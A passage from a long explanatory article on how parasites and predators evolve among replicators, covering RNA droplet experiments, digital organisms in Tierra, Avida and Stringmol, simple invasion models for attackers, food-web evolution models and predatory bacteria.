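Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, extended the same experiment to 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours. Until about round 190, three host lineages swung between near absence and almost complete dominance. After that all three persisted, along with two parasite lineages. Two more runs, started with droplets from about a third of the way through the first, also ended with several hosts and parasites coexisting fairly stably, though with different mutations.

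The researchers then measured which replicases copied which RNAs. At round 120 there were two main hosts, each copied only by its own replicase, and one parasite that relied on the second host. By round 228 the second host's replicase copied all five lineages. The first host could use either that replicase or its own, and the third host largely depended on the second host's. One parasite could multiply only with the second host. The other could use all three replicases, but none copied it very efficiently.

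Mizuuchi and colleagues simulated the removal of one member at a time. Without the specialised parasite, the second host displaced the first. Without the general parasite, the first host displaced the second, and the specialised parasite died out with it. In the simulations, each parasite therefore kept one host from eliminating the other. A laboratory run confirmed that the specialised parasite disappears without the second host. The researchers could not test the other removals because the missing RNA soon reappeared, probably from contamination or as a new deletion.

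The simulation does not explain everything. When the researchers restarted the experiment with one purified sequence from each lineage, four of the five persisted for at least 22 rounds, but the third host died out. In the original population, it may have been supported by an RNA that the researchers did not isolate. The distinction between hosts and parasites is also not strict. In an earlier experiment, random mutations had left about 60 per cent of the host RNAs without a working replicase, so many full-length "hosts" depended on replicase from other RNAs.

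### The same molecules can die out

Stable coexistence depends on how the droplets mix and how often fresh material replaces old. Yoshiyama, Ichii and colleagues (2018), in *Automated in vitro evolution of a translation-coupled RNA replication system*, let the host RNA evolve for more than 400 hours in an automated reactor that stirred and replenished the droplets. With gentle stirring, the host evolved faster copying but no resistance to parasites. With stronger stirring, it evolved resistance but did not copy faster on its own. Stronger stirring may favour resistance because hosts meet parasites more often, but the researchers ran each condition only once and did not draw that conclusion.

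In the longest experiment, reported in *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, Yukawa and colleagues (2026) kept RNA from the earlier, diverse population in a reactor of this kind for 5,000 hours, or about 1,600 generations. The population lost its diversity, and in the later stages it frequently died out. Very competitive parasites had appeared, and the hosts that came to dominate copied themselves less well than earlier hosts had.

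Yukawa and colleagues trace the loss of diversity mainly to frequent dilution, which left less time for copying. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) puts more weight on constant mixing, which kept hosts from escaping their parasites. It adds that once hosts were scarce, harmful mutations could build up by chance and make them scarcer still. The two explanations are compatible, since the reactor changed both conditions at once. *compositional memory matters for early molecular systems* (2026) models partial mixing, in which compartments exchange only some of their contents and so keep part of their earlier composition from round to round.

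### Has any molecule become a predator?

None of the RNA experiments above produced a predator. The parasites harm hosts by occupying the replicase, and the hosts that fail to copy themselves disappear through dilution. No parasite breaks a host apart or builds copies of itself from the pieces.

In 2013 Teruo Fujii and Yannick Rondelez described a predator and prey made of short DNA strands, supplied with a few enzymes. The prey strand multiplies with the help of a fixed template. A predator strand binds to a prey strand, and an enzyme then extends the prey into a second predator. Another enzyme steadily breaks down both kinds, and their numbers rise and fall in staggered cycles. This is predation in the full sense, because the prey's material becomes part of the new predator. The predator can be a very simple molecule because the supplied enzymes carry out most of the reactions. But the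 researchers designed the sequences to interact this way, and as Bansho and colleagues point out, the DNA did not evolve.

Other chemists work with replicators that need no enzymes. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* describes a helical peptide, a short chain of amino acids, that lines up smaller fragments so that they join into a copy of it. Sijbren Otto's group at the University of Groningen uses building blocks that link into rings. The rings stack into fibres, which help more rings of the same kind to form. Stirring breaks the fibres into pieces that keep growing. The links can open and re-form, so material from one kind of ring can end up in another. In 2018 the group reported that replicators made from one building block helped a second kind to form from a slightly different building block, and that the second kind then consumed the first.

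This comes closer to undesigned predation than anything in the RNA work. It is doubtful that it evolved, though, because the second kind arose when the chemists added a second building block, not through selection among inherited copying errors. It may also be less like predation than like the growth of large crystals in a solution as small ones dissolve, where material moves from one to the other without any attack.

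Copying errors do not seem to be what keeps predators from evolving in the droplets. Furubayashi and colleagues put the error rate of Qβ replicase at about one in 100,000 letters, so about 98 per cent of copies of a 2,040-letter host have no such errors. By the error-threshold formula, a molecule that copies twice as fast as its mutants could be up to about 69,000 letters long at that rate, more than 30 times the length of the host. This leaves room for more genes, but the host has only one, which makes a copying enzyme. A predator would need something that cuts up rivals and spares its own kind.

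Cutting up a rival would not help an RNA much either. Replicase uses building blocks that carry chemical energy, and broken-down RNA yields mostly spent ones, so the attacker would gain little usable material. Its main benefit would be less competition for the replicase, which is interference rather than predation. Droplets also receive fresh building blocks every five hours, or continuously in the reactors, so the RNA never faces the lasting shortage that Oparin thought drove the first organisms to eat one another.

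## Do parasites evolve among self-copying programs?

Chemistry limits what one RNA can take from another, but in a computer world the programmer sets those limits and can trace every copying error and its effects. Barricelli's rows of numbers, the earliest such worlds, already contained parasites.

Barricelli's computer in Princeton had so little memory that the row of numbers was only 512 squares long. Positive numbers copied themselves to the right and negative ones to the left. Under one of his rules, if a 3 landed where a 1 had stood in the previous generation, it made a second copy one square from its starting point. Numbers could therefore multiply faster in groups than alone, which is how his symbioorganisms arose. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, repeated some of the experiments. They note that he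 also found groups that could copy themselves only in the presence of a host, which sometimes survived and sometimes died. He had not written parasites into the rules. However, the rules did the copying and the numbers contained no instructions for it, so the method of copying could not evolve.

### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a simulated computer he designed for programs that carry their own copying instructions. Its memory, which he called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a stretch of the soup and has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running a few instructions each. Ray compared processor time to energy and memory to living space.

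A program can write only to its own block of memory and to a second block it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and run other programs' code. It finds code by searching in both directions for a short marker pattern, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away.

When programs fill 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts removing them from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and rise as those above them are removed. A program whose instructions cause errors rises faster, so the reaper mostly removes old or faulty programs.

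Tierra mutates programs in several ways. It flips one randomly chosen bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions it runs. It also flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, so between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of an 80-instruction program contains an error. Instructions occasionally give the wrong result too, for example by adding two instead of one.

Ray started each run with a single 80-instruction program, the ancestor, which he had written by hand to test the simulator. The ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts their positions to get its length, reserves that much memory and calls a copying routine in the second half of its code. It executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one. After about 400,000 instructions, the soup holds some 375 programs and the reaper starts killing programs.

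### From parasites to cheaters

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions executed. In the case Ray traced, a flipped bit turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 and copied only its first 45 instructions, which left out the copying routine. When the short offspring called that routine, the system found it in a neighbour, and the offspring's processor ran it there.

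This resembles the deletion that turns a Qβ RNA into a parasite, but an RNA ties up the replicase that copies it, whereas many processors can run the same code at once. Tierra's parasites harm their hosts only by competing with them. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail, the errors push them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover, so the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

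Some programs of 79 instructions were immune. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it multiplied a little and then died out, but the same parasite persisted indefinitely alongside the ancestor. Programs of this length dominated some runs for long periods in which parasites kept appearing and failing. Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions managed to invade. The one Ray tested had descended from the 45-instruction parasite in one step, in which seven instructions of unknown origin replaced one. Fourteen other variants of the same length could not invade.

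Hyperparasites exploited the parasites, which died out. One hyperparasite that Ray examined was 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. It can copy itself unaided. When a parasite's processor runs the hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control to the parasite and replaces the parasite's stored position and length with the hyperparasite's. From then on, the processor makes copies of the hyperparasite.

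This left a population of close relatives, and cooperation evolved among them. Programs of 61 instructions could copy themselves only next to a similar program, because part of their code sent the processor through the end of the neighbour and back. Ray thinks cooperation spread because it let programs be 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor. Cheaters of only 27 instructions then invaded by sitting between two cooperating programs and capturing the processor as it passed from one to the other.

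In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a longer account of the work, Ray wrote that the succession took about a billion instructions. That would have taken about three and a half days on the laptop he used for development. He described examples of each step but did not count the runs in which it occurred, so it is unclear how often the full sequence happens.

Parasites also kept other programs from disappearing. Ray switched off mutation and let hosts of 20 different lengths compete over a run of 30 million instructions, after which only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the trial with the 45-instruction parasite present, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

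### Parasites and complexity in Avida

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, used Avida, a later system modelled on Tierra, to test whether parasites make their hosts more complex. Hosts obtained the resources for copying themselves by performing any of nine logic functions on numbers, and each function gave them the same amount. The programs had only one such function built in, NAND, and the researchers measured the complexity of each function by the smallest number of NANDs needed to perform it. NOT needs one. The hardest function, EQU, needs five, and the shortest program that performs it takes nearly 20 instructions.

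A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. At the start, hosts and parasites could perform only the NOT function, and any parasite could meet any host. The researchers made 50 runs with parasites and 50 without, each lasting about 8,000 generations at the ancestral host's replication rate.

EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 runs with parasites and in none of the runs without them. In an earlier Avida study it evolved in 23 of 50 runs without parasites, but programs in that study earned larger rewards for harder functions. When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through, hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites but more complex than those that never had any.

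A host can escape its parasites by switching to a function they lack. That alone would not make hosts more complex, since they could switch back and forth between two easy functions. But the parasites came to perform four or five functions each, so hosts could not safely return to a function they had abandoned and had to find new ones, which were usually harder. To test this explanation, the researchers kept one resistant host, then one parasite able to infect it, and repeated the cycle for 50 rounds. This removed the variety that the parasites had accumulated, and the hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites. Hosts that faced a fixed set of parasites, or a replay of the parasites from an earlier run, became more complex than hosts without parasites but less complex than hosts that coevolved with them. So part of the effect depends on hosts and parasites responding to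 each other.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether parasites arise, because the researchers put them in and chose the 80 per cent. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* notes that a free-living program in Avida cannot evolve into a parasite, or a parasite into a free-living program. The parasites also died out in 12 of the 50 runs.

### Slower copying as a defence

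Stringmol is closer to the RNA experiments because each program is a string of symbols that binds to another string and copies it, as a replicase copies RNA, instead of copying itself. In earlier versions any string could meet any other, and fast-copying parasites soon drove the system to extinction. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, instead placed the strings on a grid of 12,500 cells, where they could bind only to neighbours. Each of 20 runs started with 100 copies of a hand-written string of 65 symbols.

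Short parasites arose almost at once. Twelve runs died out, and eight were still going after 2 million steps. In the surviving runs, hosts spread into empty cells and parasites followed them, forming travelling waves like those in Takeuchi and Hogeweg's model. So spatial structure protected only the runs that lasted long enough for the waves to form.

The hosts then evolved to copy more slowly. Before copying its partner, a string overwrote itself with its own code, which changed nothing but took time. Suppose a host has 60 symbols, its parasite has 12, and copying takes one step per symbol. The parasite is then copied five times as fast. If every reaction takes 60 extra steps, copying takes 120 steps for the host and 72 for the parasite, so the parasite is copied only about 1.7 times as fast. Some version of this delay evolved in every run. It also roughly doubled the mutation rate, because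 errors could occur during the overwriting too.

Hosts also evolved to recognise their own kind. In one run that Hickinbotham and colleagues examined, the reaction passed control to the partner string, and copying went ahead only if the partner contained an instruction to pass control back. Parasites without it were not copied and got stuck in useless reactions. New parasites with the instruction soon appeared, mostly from mutated hosts rather than earlier parasites. The hosts evolved two more checks, and at one point only 323 of 5,671 reactions, about 6 per cent, were parasitic. With so few parasites left, simpler hosts gained the advantage, the checks disappeared and parasites returned, as Koonin and colleagues' argument about the burden of defence predicts.

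One version of Stringmol has had no parasites. Clark, Hickinbotham and Stepney (2017), in *Semantic closure demonstrated by the evolution of a universal constructor architecture*, followed a design by von Neumann, in which some strings store the genetic information and others read and copy it. The system still died, because a mutation in the reading machinery produced faulty machinery, which produced more faults until nothing worked. The researchers think the absence of parasites needs more study, but it shows that even among programs in one language, the way copying is organised affects whether parasites appear.

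### Why so few predators?

Tierra's programs contain very little that a predator could use. Taylor (1999), in *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, observed that Tierra has no equivalent of matter. When a program copies itself, the instructions simply appear in memory, so it has no reason to get them by breaking up a neighbour. Programs do not really compete for energy either, because every program receives processor time. They do compete for memory, but the system allocates it centrally, so even a program that could kill its neighbour would have no special claim to the space.

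A program can usefully take only information from another, in the form of code to run. Reading the code leaves it intact, which is why Tierra's exploiters are parasites. Write protection also prevents a program from damaging its neighbours.

The hyperparasite comes closest to predation, since it takes all of its victim's processor time and the victim never copies itself again. But it does not attack, because it captures only processors that run its code and leaves the victim's code intact.

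Stringmol's rules also discourage predation. Making symbols uses up no resources, and a new string can only go into an empty cell, so a string cannot overwrite a neighbour to make room for its offspring. Even so, something like predation evolved late in the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues examined closely. When one kind of string reacted with a host, the host's tail broke off and attached to the attacker. The remaining stump could not copy itself, but it could take part in reactions that copied the attacker. The researchers call the attacker a parasite, but by the definition used here it is at least partly a predator, because it destroys the host and uses the remains to multiply.

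Ray thought that predation would matter if it appeared. For example, once one alga starts to engulf others, every alga is under selection to avoid being eaten. He also suggested conserving instructions, so that programs would have to collect them before making copies. In 1999, Taylor knew of no one who had tried this. Programs in Taylor's own system, Cosmos, competed for energy tokens but could not read one another's code, which ruled out parasites like Tierra's. In other worlds, programs can steal energy or overwrite their neighbours.

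### Do these worlds run out of novelty?

Predators might also be missing because evolution in these worlds stops too soon. Standish writes in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that Tierra and Avida produce a rich variety at first but "ultimately peter out". He tested this by estimating how much of each Tierran program's code affects how it interacts with others. Over a run of 6 billion instructions, the programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but much of the added code did nothing and their complexity did not increase. The ancestor scored about 70, while a 397-instruction program from the middle of the run scored about 34.

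Ray's results show a similar limit. When selection favoured short programs, they shrank to between 22 and 30 instructions within as little as 300 million executed instructions and got no shorter, however long the run continued. When selection favoured no particular length, programs of around 80 instructions abruptly gave way to programs of 400 to 800. Two of these populations died out after their programs grew still longer. Ray suspected that the programs had "melted" because the mutation rate stayed the same while they grew, which would have taken them past the error threshold. At one copying error per 1,000 instructions, only about 37 per cent of copies of a 1,000-instruction program are perfect.

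*Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* reports that adaptive success also levelled off in several systems other than Tierra, and attributes this partly to their small, uniform environments. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) concludes that most such systems soon stop producing anything fundamentally new. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) suggests that the difficulty of overcoming this limit points to "profound philosophical or scientific blind spots" in our understanding of natural evolution.

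One reply is that the runs were too short, and Standish allows that real complexity may take much longer to build up. In a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, a technique that human programmers also use. The program was 36 instructions long, less than half the ancestor's length, but its copying routine was more intricate. However, it still did only what the ancestor did, though more efficiently.

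Other researchers have made the environment richer. Avida's programs grew more complex when researchers rewarded them for arithmetic tasks. Zaman and colleagues showed that parasites can have the same effect without extra rewards for harder functions, though their hosts had only nine functions to discover, so complexity could not rise beyond EQU, the hardest of them. Barricelli had earlier found that worlds with one set of rules throughout did not keep evolving, but worlds with different rules in different patches stayed active for longer. These effects are hard to compare between systems, partly because, as López-Díaz and colleagues note, some measures in a toolbox for detecting open-ended evolution make sense only in Avida.

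Taylor argues that evolution needs a continuing source of pressure, which in nature comes largely from other evolving organisms. Tierra's parasites supplied some of that pressure, but write protection limited what else programs could do to one another. Ray had a good reason for the protection, since programs in Core War, an earlier game in which they could overwrite each other freely, were too fragile to evolve for long. With the protection in place, however, longer runs alone would be unlikely to produce Tierran programs that break up their neighbours.

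## When does eating a rival pay better than competing with it?

Tierra's programs could not break up their neighbours, and the RNA in the droplets would have gained little by doing so. Where neither limit applies, a variant that attacks its rivals spreads only if it gains more from its victims than it loses by making weapons.

Start with a population that has grown until its food supports no more. On average each member leaves just enough copies to replace itself, so the growth rate is zero. A mutant then appears that feeds and copies itself like the others but also carries equipment for attack, such as a digestive enzyme or extra instructions. The equipment lowers its growth rate by *c*. If each attacker catches a fraction *a* of its rivals per unit of time, and there are *N* rivals, it kills *a* × *N* of them. A fraction *e* of what each victim loses becomes the attacker's own growth. This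 fraction is the conversion efficiency, and if attacker and victim are the same size, it is also the number of new attackers that one victim yields. The mutant's growth rate is therefore *e* × *a* × *N* − *c*, and it spreads while rare if

*e* × *a* × *N* > *c*.

Suppose there are 1,000 rivals, the attack rate *a* is 0.0002 and the cost *c* is 0.05. An attacker then kills 0.2 rivals per unit of time. If the conversion efficiency *e* is 0.1, those kills yield 0.02 new attackers, which is less than the cost, so the mutant's line dies out. If *e* is 0.5, they yield 0.1, and the line grows by 5 per cent per unit of time. At the lower efficiency, an attacker would need *c*/(*e* × *a*) = 0.05/0.00002 = 2,500 rivals within reach to break even.

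Even a mutant with a positive growth rate can die by accident before it leaves any copies. *Emergence and maintenance of biodiversity in an evolutionary food-web model* (Brännström, Loeuille and colleagues, 2010) uses the standard result that if a mutant copies itself at rate *b* and dies at rate *d*, its line survives with probability (*b* − *d*)/*b*. If the more efficient attacker copies itself once per unit of time and dies at a rate of 0.95, that probability is 5 per cent, so the trait would typically have to arise about 20 times before it took hold.

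### What a victim is worth

Conversion efficiency is always below 1, since a consumer cannot create matter. Models of evolving food webs usually give it a fixed value, often 0.45 for eating plants and 0.85 for eating animals. In *Identifying conversion efficiency as a key mechanism underlying food webs adaptive evolution*, Fritsch, Billiard and Champagnat (2019) argue against a fixed value because experiments point to a best prey size. Small prey take a lot of handling per unit of mass, while large prey are harder to hunt and the predator may eat only part of them.

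Size also matters, because the number of offspring a predator gets from each victim is the conversion efficiency times the victim's mass, divided by the predator's mass. A predator with an efficiency of 0.5 that is ten times as heavy as its victims gets 0.05 offspring from each. If nothing else changes, the attacker in the example would then need 5,000 rivals instead of 500 to break even. A bigger body may raise the attack rate enough to make up for this, but that is a separate assumption.

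The simple condition can leave out other predators and interference from competitors because the mutant differs from its rivals only in its weapons, so everything else affects both alike. Fritsch and colleagues' general formula includes these losses, and their mutant invades if its gains from feeding exceed its total losses.

### Killing without eating

An attacker that cannot digest its victims has a conversion efficiency of zero, but each death still leaves food for others. In a well-mixed population, all survivors have equal access to that food, including the victim's own kind, so the killers' only advantage is that their rivals die faster. *P* killers raise the rivals' death rate by *a* × *P*, while each killer loses *c*. Killers therefore become more common only when *P* exceeds *c*/*a*, which is 250 with the numbers above, or a quarter of a population of 1,000.

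In 1981 Chao and Levin compared the two situations using bacteria that release colicins, toxins that kill related strains. In liquid, the producers beat sensitive bacteria only if they started above a certain frequency, as the calculation suggests. In soft agar, where each bacterium grows into a colony of identical descendants, the producers gained an advantage even when they started out rare. A producing colony kills the sensitive bacteria around it, and the extra food in the cleared zone more than makes up for its slower growth.

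The formula can include this effect. Each rival uses enough food to support one replicator, so if a fraction *s* of the food freed by a death goes to the killer's own offspring, the attacker gains (*e* + *s*) × *a* × *N*. In the mixed flask, *s* is about one in a thousand and makes almost no difference, but it could be large in a colony. The attacker with a conversion efficiency of 0.1, which fails in the flask, would spread if *s* were above 0.15. Spatial structure can therefore help inefficient predators evolve, as it does poisoners.

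Too much separation removes the benefit of killing rivals, because the killers meet their victims only where the two populations touch. *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions* (2019) reports that bacteria producing toxins called colicins lose some of their advantage when bacteria are sparse or when each strain grows in its own patches, and that sensitive strains can then coexist with them or even win. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* (2021) notes that experiments with such toxins over large distances support this.

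Some bacteria carry dormant viruses that can emerge and kill neighbouring bacteria. *Temperate Bacterial Viruses as Double-Edged Swords in Bacterial Warfare* compares these viruses with toxins. Unlike a toxin molecule, a virus may make many copies of itself inside each victim, so a few carriers can release a weapon that multiplies as it spreads. Turning victims into copies can thus make up for being rare, as it can for an efficient predator.

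### Eating one's own kind

A predator that eats a close copy of itself destroys one copy of its predatory trait and gains only *e* copies. Since *e* is below 1, a clone that eats its own members shrinks. More generally, if a victim has probability *r* of carrying the trait through shared ancestry, each kill adds *e* copies and removes *r* on average. Cannibalism then spreads only if (*e* − *r*) × *a* × *N* exceeds *c*.

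At a conversion efficiency of 0.5, the attacker in the example gains 0.1 per unit of time if its victims are unrelated to it. If they are all half-siblings (*r* = 0.25), it gains 0.05, which is only enough to break even. If they are all full siblings (*r* = 0.5), it gains nothing however many it eats. Replicators that copy themselves without mating often have identical copies as their nearest neighbours, so they would need a way to recognise and spare their own kind, which would add to *c*.

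The calculation assumes that a victim and a newborn are equally valuable, which is not always true. *Filial cannibalism of Nabis pseudoferus is not evolutionarily optimal foraging strategy* (2024) examines a predatory bug that eats its own offspring. In a model based on measurements of the bug, cannibalism raised the number of offspring an individual produced over its life but reduced the number of descendants alive at the end of the season. The eaten offspring would have had descendants, and the young produced from the meal hatched and began to reproduce later than the eaten offspring would have. In the laboratory, the bugs did not turn their victims into enough new young to compensate.

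Relatedness limits cannibalism but doesn't rule it out. A relative that would probably have starved anyway is a smaller loss, which may be why animals do eat their siblings when food is short. Spadefoot toad tadpoles, for example, eat one another more often when other prey is scarce, according to *Non-Random Sibling Cannibalism in the Marine Gastropod Crepidula coquimbensis*. *Cannibalism in invasive, native and biocontrol populations of the harlequin ladybird* describes experiments in which selective breeding quickly produced strains of flour beetle with different levels of cannibalism. It also lists risks besides the loss of kin, since a cannibal can catch its victim's diseases or be injured or killed in the attack.

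### When predator and prey share a food

The attacker in the example both eats its rivals and competes with them, which ecologists call intraguild predation. *A Theoretical Framework for Intraguild Predation* (Holt and Polis, 1997) analyses it with models of one food, one prey and one predator that eats both. In these models, the two consumers can coexist only if the prey can survive on a lower level of the shared food than the predator can (summarised in Holt and Huxel, 2007, *Alternative Prey and the Dynamics of Intraguild Predation*). Otherwise the predator reduces the food to a level at which the prey would starve even without attacks. The predator must also gain enough from eating the prey to make up for being the worse competitor.

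These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, as the example shows. The rivals are the better competitors, because being armed lowers an attacker's growth rate by 0.05. At a conversion efficiency of 0.5, the attackers still invade and multiply. Once there are 900 of them, they raise each surviving rival's death rate by 0.18, more than three times the rival's advantage from being unarmed, and the rivals die out. This assumes that the attackers don't attack one another.

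At an efficiency of 0.1, a single attacker among 1,000 rivals fails, but so does a single rival among 900 attackers. Whichever kind is established keeps the other out. Holt and Polis's equations also produce such alternative stable states. They predict that the prey dominates where food is scarce, the predator dominates where it is plentiful, and the two coexist in between. Part of the reason is that an attacker with low efficiency needs 2,500 rivals, and a poor environment may never support that many.

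In a population made up entirely of attackers, each bears the burden of a weapon it rarely uses. If a mutant loses the weapon but keeps whatever stops the attackers from killing one another, it saves 0.05, isn't attacked, and spreads. Once the armed kind has dwindled, unprotected rivals could return. Koonin and colleagues argue along the same lines about hosts that lose their defences against parasites. This suggests that a population that takes over by killing its rivals may not stay dominant.

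Predation among competitors is common in nature, although basic theory allows them to coexist only in a narrow range of conditions (*Reciprocal intraguild predation and predator coexistence*, 2018). Other foods partly explain this mismatch. Holt and Huxel found that prey with a food of its own need not be the better competitor for the shared food to coexist with its predator. A predator with enough food of its own need not benefit from eating its rival at all, and the attack is then a form of interference. However, extra foods could also make the populations swing widely, or support so many of both consumers that they wiped out the shared food. The more detailed the model, the less it supports any single rule about which species wins. Even a classic model with only three species shows six kinds of behaviour (Ruggieri and Schreiber, *The Dynamics of the Schoener-Polis-Holt Model of Intra-Guild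 Predation*, 2005).

### Running for life or for dinner

The attack rate can also change as prey evolve to escape. If the prey in the example halved it, the efficient attacker would gain 0.05 per unit of time and only break even. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, argued that the lineage under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. They called this the life-dinner principle, because prey that lose a chase die, while predators that lose one only miss a meal. Other things being equal, prey should therefore be ahead.

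McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested this mathematically and found that other things are often not equal. Predators are usually much rarer than their prey, so a predator takes part in many chases and an individual prey animal in few. Dawkins later called the resulting weakness of selection on prey the rare-enemy principle. In their first model, selection is stronger on the prey only if

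*b* < (*ap*)² × (predators/prey) × (*μ*_pred/*μ*_prey),

where *b* measures how readily poor hunting starves a predator, *a* is how often each predator attacks, *p* is the fraction of attacks that succeed, and *μ* is each species' death rate from other causes. If a predator attacks once per unit of time, half its attacks succeed and the other death rates are equal, *b* must be below 0.25 when the two species are equally numerous. With 100 prey for each predator it must be below 0.0025, so selection on the prey is the stronger only if missed meals hardly matter to the predator.

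In their second model, both species evolve running speed. Where prey greatly outnumbered predators, the predators ended up faster on average, and in extreme cases nearly every attack succeeded. Where the numbers were closer, the prey were faster on average, but the predators still caught some of them, because predators that nearly always fail are under strong selection to improve. The model assumes that running faster has no drawbacks and keeps both populations at a fixed size. It still suggests that prey defences do little to stop a new predator, because selection on the prey to escape is weak while the predator is rare and strengthens only as it becomes common.

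### Food webs grown from one ancestor

The calculations so far concern one predator and one prey, but several groups have simulated whole food webs that evolve from a single ancestor. Many of their models build on one that Nicolas Loeuille and Michel Loreau published in 2005, which Brännström and colleagues credit as the first model of food-web evolution to include body size and its effect on metabolism. In the 2005 model, a species' body mass is its only evolving trait and determines what it eats, what eats it and what it competes with. Mutants are up to 20 per cent heavier or lighter than their parents. Species can eat only smaller species, which rules out cannibalism. The model produces layered webs that barely change once formed, because a mutant that displaces a species of similar mass also takes over its predators and prey.

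Brännström and colleagues, including Loeuille and Loreau, revised the model so that feeding depends on the ratio of consumer to prey body mass and mutations are small. A typical consumer does best on prey about a twentieth of its own mass. Eight kinds of consumer evolved from one ancestor that lived on a plant-like resource, and some fed mainly on other consumers. Higher conversion efficiency produced longer food chains because less energy was lost at each step. Stronger interference between consumers produced more kinds but shorter chains. It kept every consumer rare, so *N* in the invasion condition was too small, and even large consumers got much of their food directly from the resource.

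Under some settings, the food web could not grow. If consumers did best on prey far smaller than themselves and could eat only a narrow range of sizes, evolving lineages had to pass through intermediate sizes at which they had nothing to eat. Mutations were too small to skip those sizes. New weapons probably face a similar difficulty, because a half-formed weapon uses resources but catches nothing.

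*Evolutionary food web model based on body masses gives realistic networks* (Allhoff, Ritterskamp and colleagues, 2015) describes a model in which preferred prey size and the range of acceptable sizes also evolve. One ancestor gave rise to about 60 species on three to four feeding levels above the resource, and the species kept replacing one another. Predators specialised on clusters of prey of similar mass, which left gaps between the clusters where a new species could grow almost undisturbed. Such a species sometimes displaced many others at once. On many measures the model's food webs resembled 51 real ones, though real species vary more in how many prey and predators they have.

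However, this result depends on how the mutants inherit their diet. In the standard version, each mutant gets a random preferred prey size, from 3 to 1,000 times smaller than itself, whatever its parent ate. Predation appeared readily because any mutant could switch to eating its relatives in a single step. When Allhoff and colleagues made the preference very strongly heritable, every species kept feeding on the resource and no predators evolved.

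Fritsch and colleagues let body mass and preferred prey size evolve freely while keeping conversion efficiency constant, and the smallest consumers became smaller than the resource they ate. A small predator gets more offspring from a given victim than a large one does, and nothing in the model made large victims harder to eat. The web filled with ever smaller species feeding on larger ones, unlike any natural food web. Making conversion less efficient for larger prey restored plausible webs, unless consumers converted prey of their own size with an efficiency of 0.45 or more (the maximum was 0.75). In that case a single species displaced all the others and lived on the resource and its own kind.

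Fritsch and colleagues offer two opposing interpretations of this and favour neither. Conversion efficiency may be the key to how food webs evolve, or such models may be too fragile to explain much. They admit that modellers, including themselves, tend to justify an assumption by the realistic webs it produces. Field data provide a further check. In *The complex structure of aquatic food webs*, García-Oliva and Wirtz (2025) classified 517 open-water species and found that the rule that larger predators eat larger prey fails for a considerable share of feeding links. Many predators of different sizes specialise on prey of the same size.

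The models' starting point matters more to the stronger claim than their realism does. Their ancestor already eats, and the rule that lets it feed on the resource also lets its descendants feed on one another. Energy use depends on body mass, so the equipment for attack requires no extra energy. In effect, *c* is zero and *a* is positive from the start. The models are therefore good evidence that predators diversify once eating others is possible and takes little energy, but poor evidence that selection would create predation where it was absent.

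The predators that evolve do not gain lasting control either. *The geometry of evolved community matrix spectra* (2022) describes food webs that grew as random species tried to invade. In webs whose feeding links formed loops, no species was simply fitter than the rest, later arrivals were not systematically better than earlier ones, and species survived for less time than in webs without loops.

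A predator that lives only on its victims is also likely to be outnumbered by them. Suppose 1,000 prey live for one unit of time on average, all of them die by predation, and predators have the same size and lifespan. At a conversion efficiency of 0.1, the 1,000 deaths in each unit of time support 100 predators, and at 0.5 they support 500. An attacker that can also live on its rivals' food can replace them completely, as the one in the example did, but then it no longer lives by eating them.

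## How have predators arisen among living things?

The ancestors in the food-web models could already eat, but the first cells on Earth could not, and their descendants had to evolve the ability. Predatory lifestyles arose independently several times across the bacterial family tree, according to *Comparative genomics of obligate predatory bacteria belonging to phylum Bdellovibrionota* (2024). *Antibiotics from predatory bacteria* (2016) lists predators in five major groups of bacteria, including the cyanobacteria, most of which live by photosynthesis.

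### How bacteria eat bacteria

Bacterial predators mostly digest their prey from outside or get inside it. *The potential of facultative predatory Actinomycetota spp. and prospects in agricultural sustainability* (2023) describes four strategies. Some predators attach to the prey's surface and dissolve the cell from outside, and others attack in groups. *Bdellovibrio bacteriovorus* settles in the periplasm, the space between the prey's two membranes, and a few species enter the cytoplasm.

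Even closely related predators can differ in small ways. *B. bacteriovorus* collides with its prey, anchors itself, makes a small opening and enters, after which the opening is sealed. *Bdellovibrio exovorus* stays outside and feeds through a hole about 0.16 micrometres wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), which remains open.

*Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium, hunts in groups that creep over surfaces. *Lifecycle of a predatory bacterium vampirizing its prey through the cell envelope* (2024) describes how its cells briefly deploy a killing apparatus when they touch their prey. They also release digestive enzymes and feed on what leaks out. Unlike *Bdellovibrio*, which must kill to multiply, *Myxococcus* can also live on dead organisms.

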